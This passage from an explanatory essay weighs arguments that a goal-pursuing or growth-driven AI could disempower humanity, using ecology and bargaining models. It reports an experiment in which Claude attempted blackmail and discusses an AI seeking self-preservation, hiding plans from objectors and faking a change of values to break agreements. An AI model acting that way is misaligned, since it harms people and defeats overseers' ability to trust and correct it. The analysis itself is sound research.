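The low scores may understate the risk, though. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning than when it treated it as a test.

### If growth is the goal itself

The dispute between Gallow and Tarsney does not apply to the imaginary AI, because it wants survival and resources from the start. Sharadin's comparison also implies that the AI is dangerous, because an enormous amount of resources always serves a growth drive better than a moderate amount. Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks do not apply either, since the AI does not care about people.

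Critics can still ask why anyone would build such an AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that some people might deliberately give an AI a goal of self-preservation because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and others because they want to interact with something more like a person. Developers of self-funding agents also have a financial motive.

Gallow's point about billionaires still applies. An AI that wants a power station may not try to seize it if the attempt would probably fail, and how much risk it would accept depends on how it values size. Thorstad also notes that, whatever an AI wants, people can question whether anyone will soon build one powerful enough to disempower humanity.

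An AI that wants to survive only as a means to another goal might give way to a more capable AI that shares that goal, so it should be easier to replace than an AI that wants its own line of copies to persist, which would not give way.

The two kinds of AI might also grow at different speeds. An AI that wants digits of pi has to spend some of its electricity on calculating them. Suppose an AI's stock of machines grows by 40% a year if it puts all its resources into building more, and by 20% if it spends half of them on pi. After 20 years, the stock would be about 840 times its original size in the first case and about 38 times in the second. But a patient pi calculator might build machines for decades before calculating any digits, and until it started, nobody could tell it from an AI that wanted growth for its own sake.

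The table compares what three routes to disaster for people would require. The last is growth without any goal, as in bacteria.

| Premise | Almost any goal | Growth drive | Growth without a goal | Who questions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system pursues goals | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Boudry, Heylighen, Responsible Intelligent Systems |
| Most goals call for survival and resources | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Gallow; Tarsney in part |
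| No amount is enough | Needed, but hard to derive | Built in | Not needed if numbers keep rising | Sharadin, Thorstad, Pihlakas |
| People need the same resources | Needed, unless the AI sees people as a threat or does harm as a side effect | Same | Needed, unless waste or damage does the harm | Bardi, Richards and colleagues |
| The AI is more capable than people | Needed | Needed, at least at getting resources | Not needed; large numbers or low needs can be enough | Thorstad; Tarsney leaves it open |
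| The AI can do without people | Needed for extinction | Needed for extinction | Needed for extinction | Richards and colleagues, Lee |

Most of the philosophical argument concerns the first three rows. For an AI with a growth drive, the outcome depends mainly on the last three, which are closer to questions ecologists study.

### What ecology adds

Thorstad asks whether an AI would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power. In ecology, a population can do that much damage without ever facing such a choice, and an AI might do so without deciding anything about people. In the earlier example with a single shared resource, the AI used only what nobody had claimed, and people still died out.

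Sharadin's argument also overlooks a factor that matters in ecology, the number of individuals. A moderate amount of resources may be enough for one AI, but a thousand systems with moderate needs use as much as one system with needs a thousand times greater. If AI systems can copy themselves, the total resources needed to give each one a basic income would have no upper limit.

Tarsney leaves open the question of when one agent's gain in power is another's loss. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with any toppings another suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza, and none loses power when another gains it. For resources, part of the answer comes from ecology. Agents become rivals when they need the same thing and there is not enough of it.

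### What ecology leaves out

Unlike bacteria, which cannot prepare for an antibiotic that nobody has invented yet, an AI could foresee that people would object if it built too many data centres. It might then hide its plans, win over some of the objectors or stop building before they objected. A competition coefficient measured while the AI was small and cautious could therefore be a poor predictor of its later behaviour.

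Experiments with several agents could help show how planning changes the result. Clark mentions POWERplay, a toolkit that Harris developed at Gladstone AI in 2022 to measure incentives to seek power in simulated worlds, some with more than one agent. The earlier experiments with language models that needed energy are poor tests of whether agents with unrelated goals would conflict on their own, because the instructions often mentioned survival or energy.

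Agents that can plan can also make deals, which the Lotka–Volterra equations don't model. Suppose people and an AI share 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 of them and leave the rest to the winner. If the AI has a 60% chance of winning, it would get an average of 48 units from a war, and people would get 32. Any agreement that gives the AI between 48 and 68 units is therefore better for both sides than fighting.

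Growth makes the agreement hard to keep. Suppose the AI expands until its chance of winning is 90%. A war is now worth 72 units to the AI and 8 to people, so the AI would reject any deal that left people more than 28. That is less than the 32 they could have expected from fighting earlier. If people foresaw this, they might attack while they still had a good chance, even though both sides would do better by keeping the original agreement.

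The AI could prevent this if it could bind itself, for example by making itself want to honour contracts. An AI with a growth drive would have a reason to do so, because a lasting even split would give it 50 units, more than the 48 it could expect from an early war. But people would need a way to check that it had really changed, because an AI that only pretended to change could break the agreement once it had grown.
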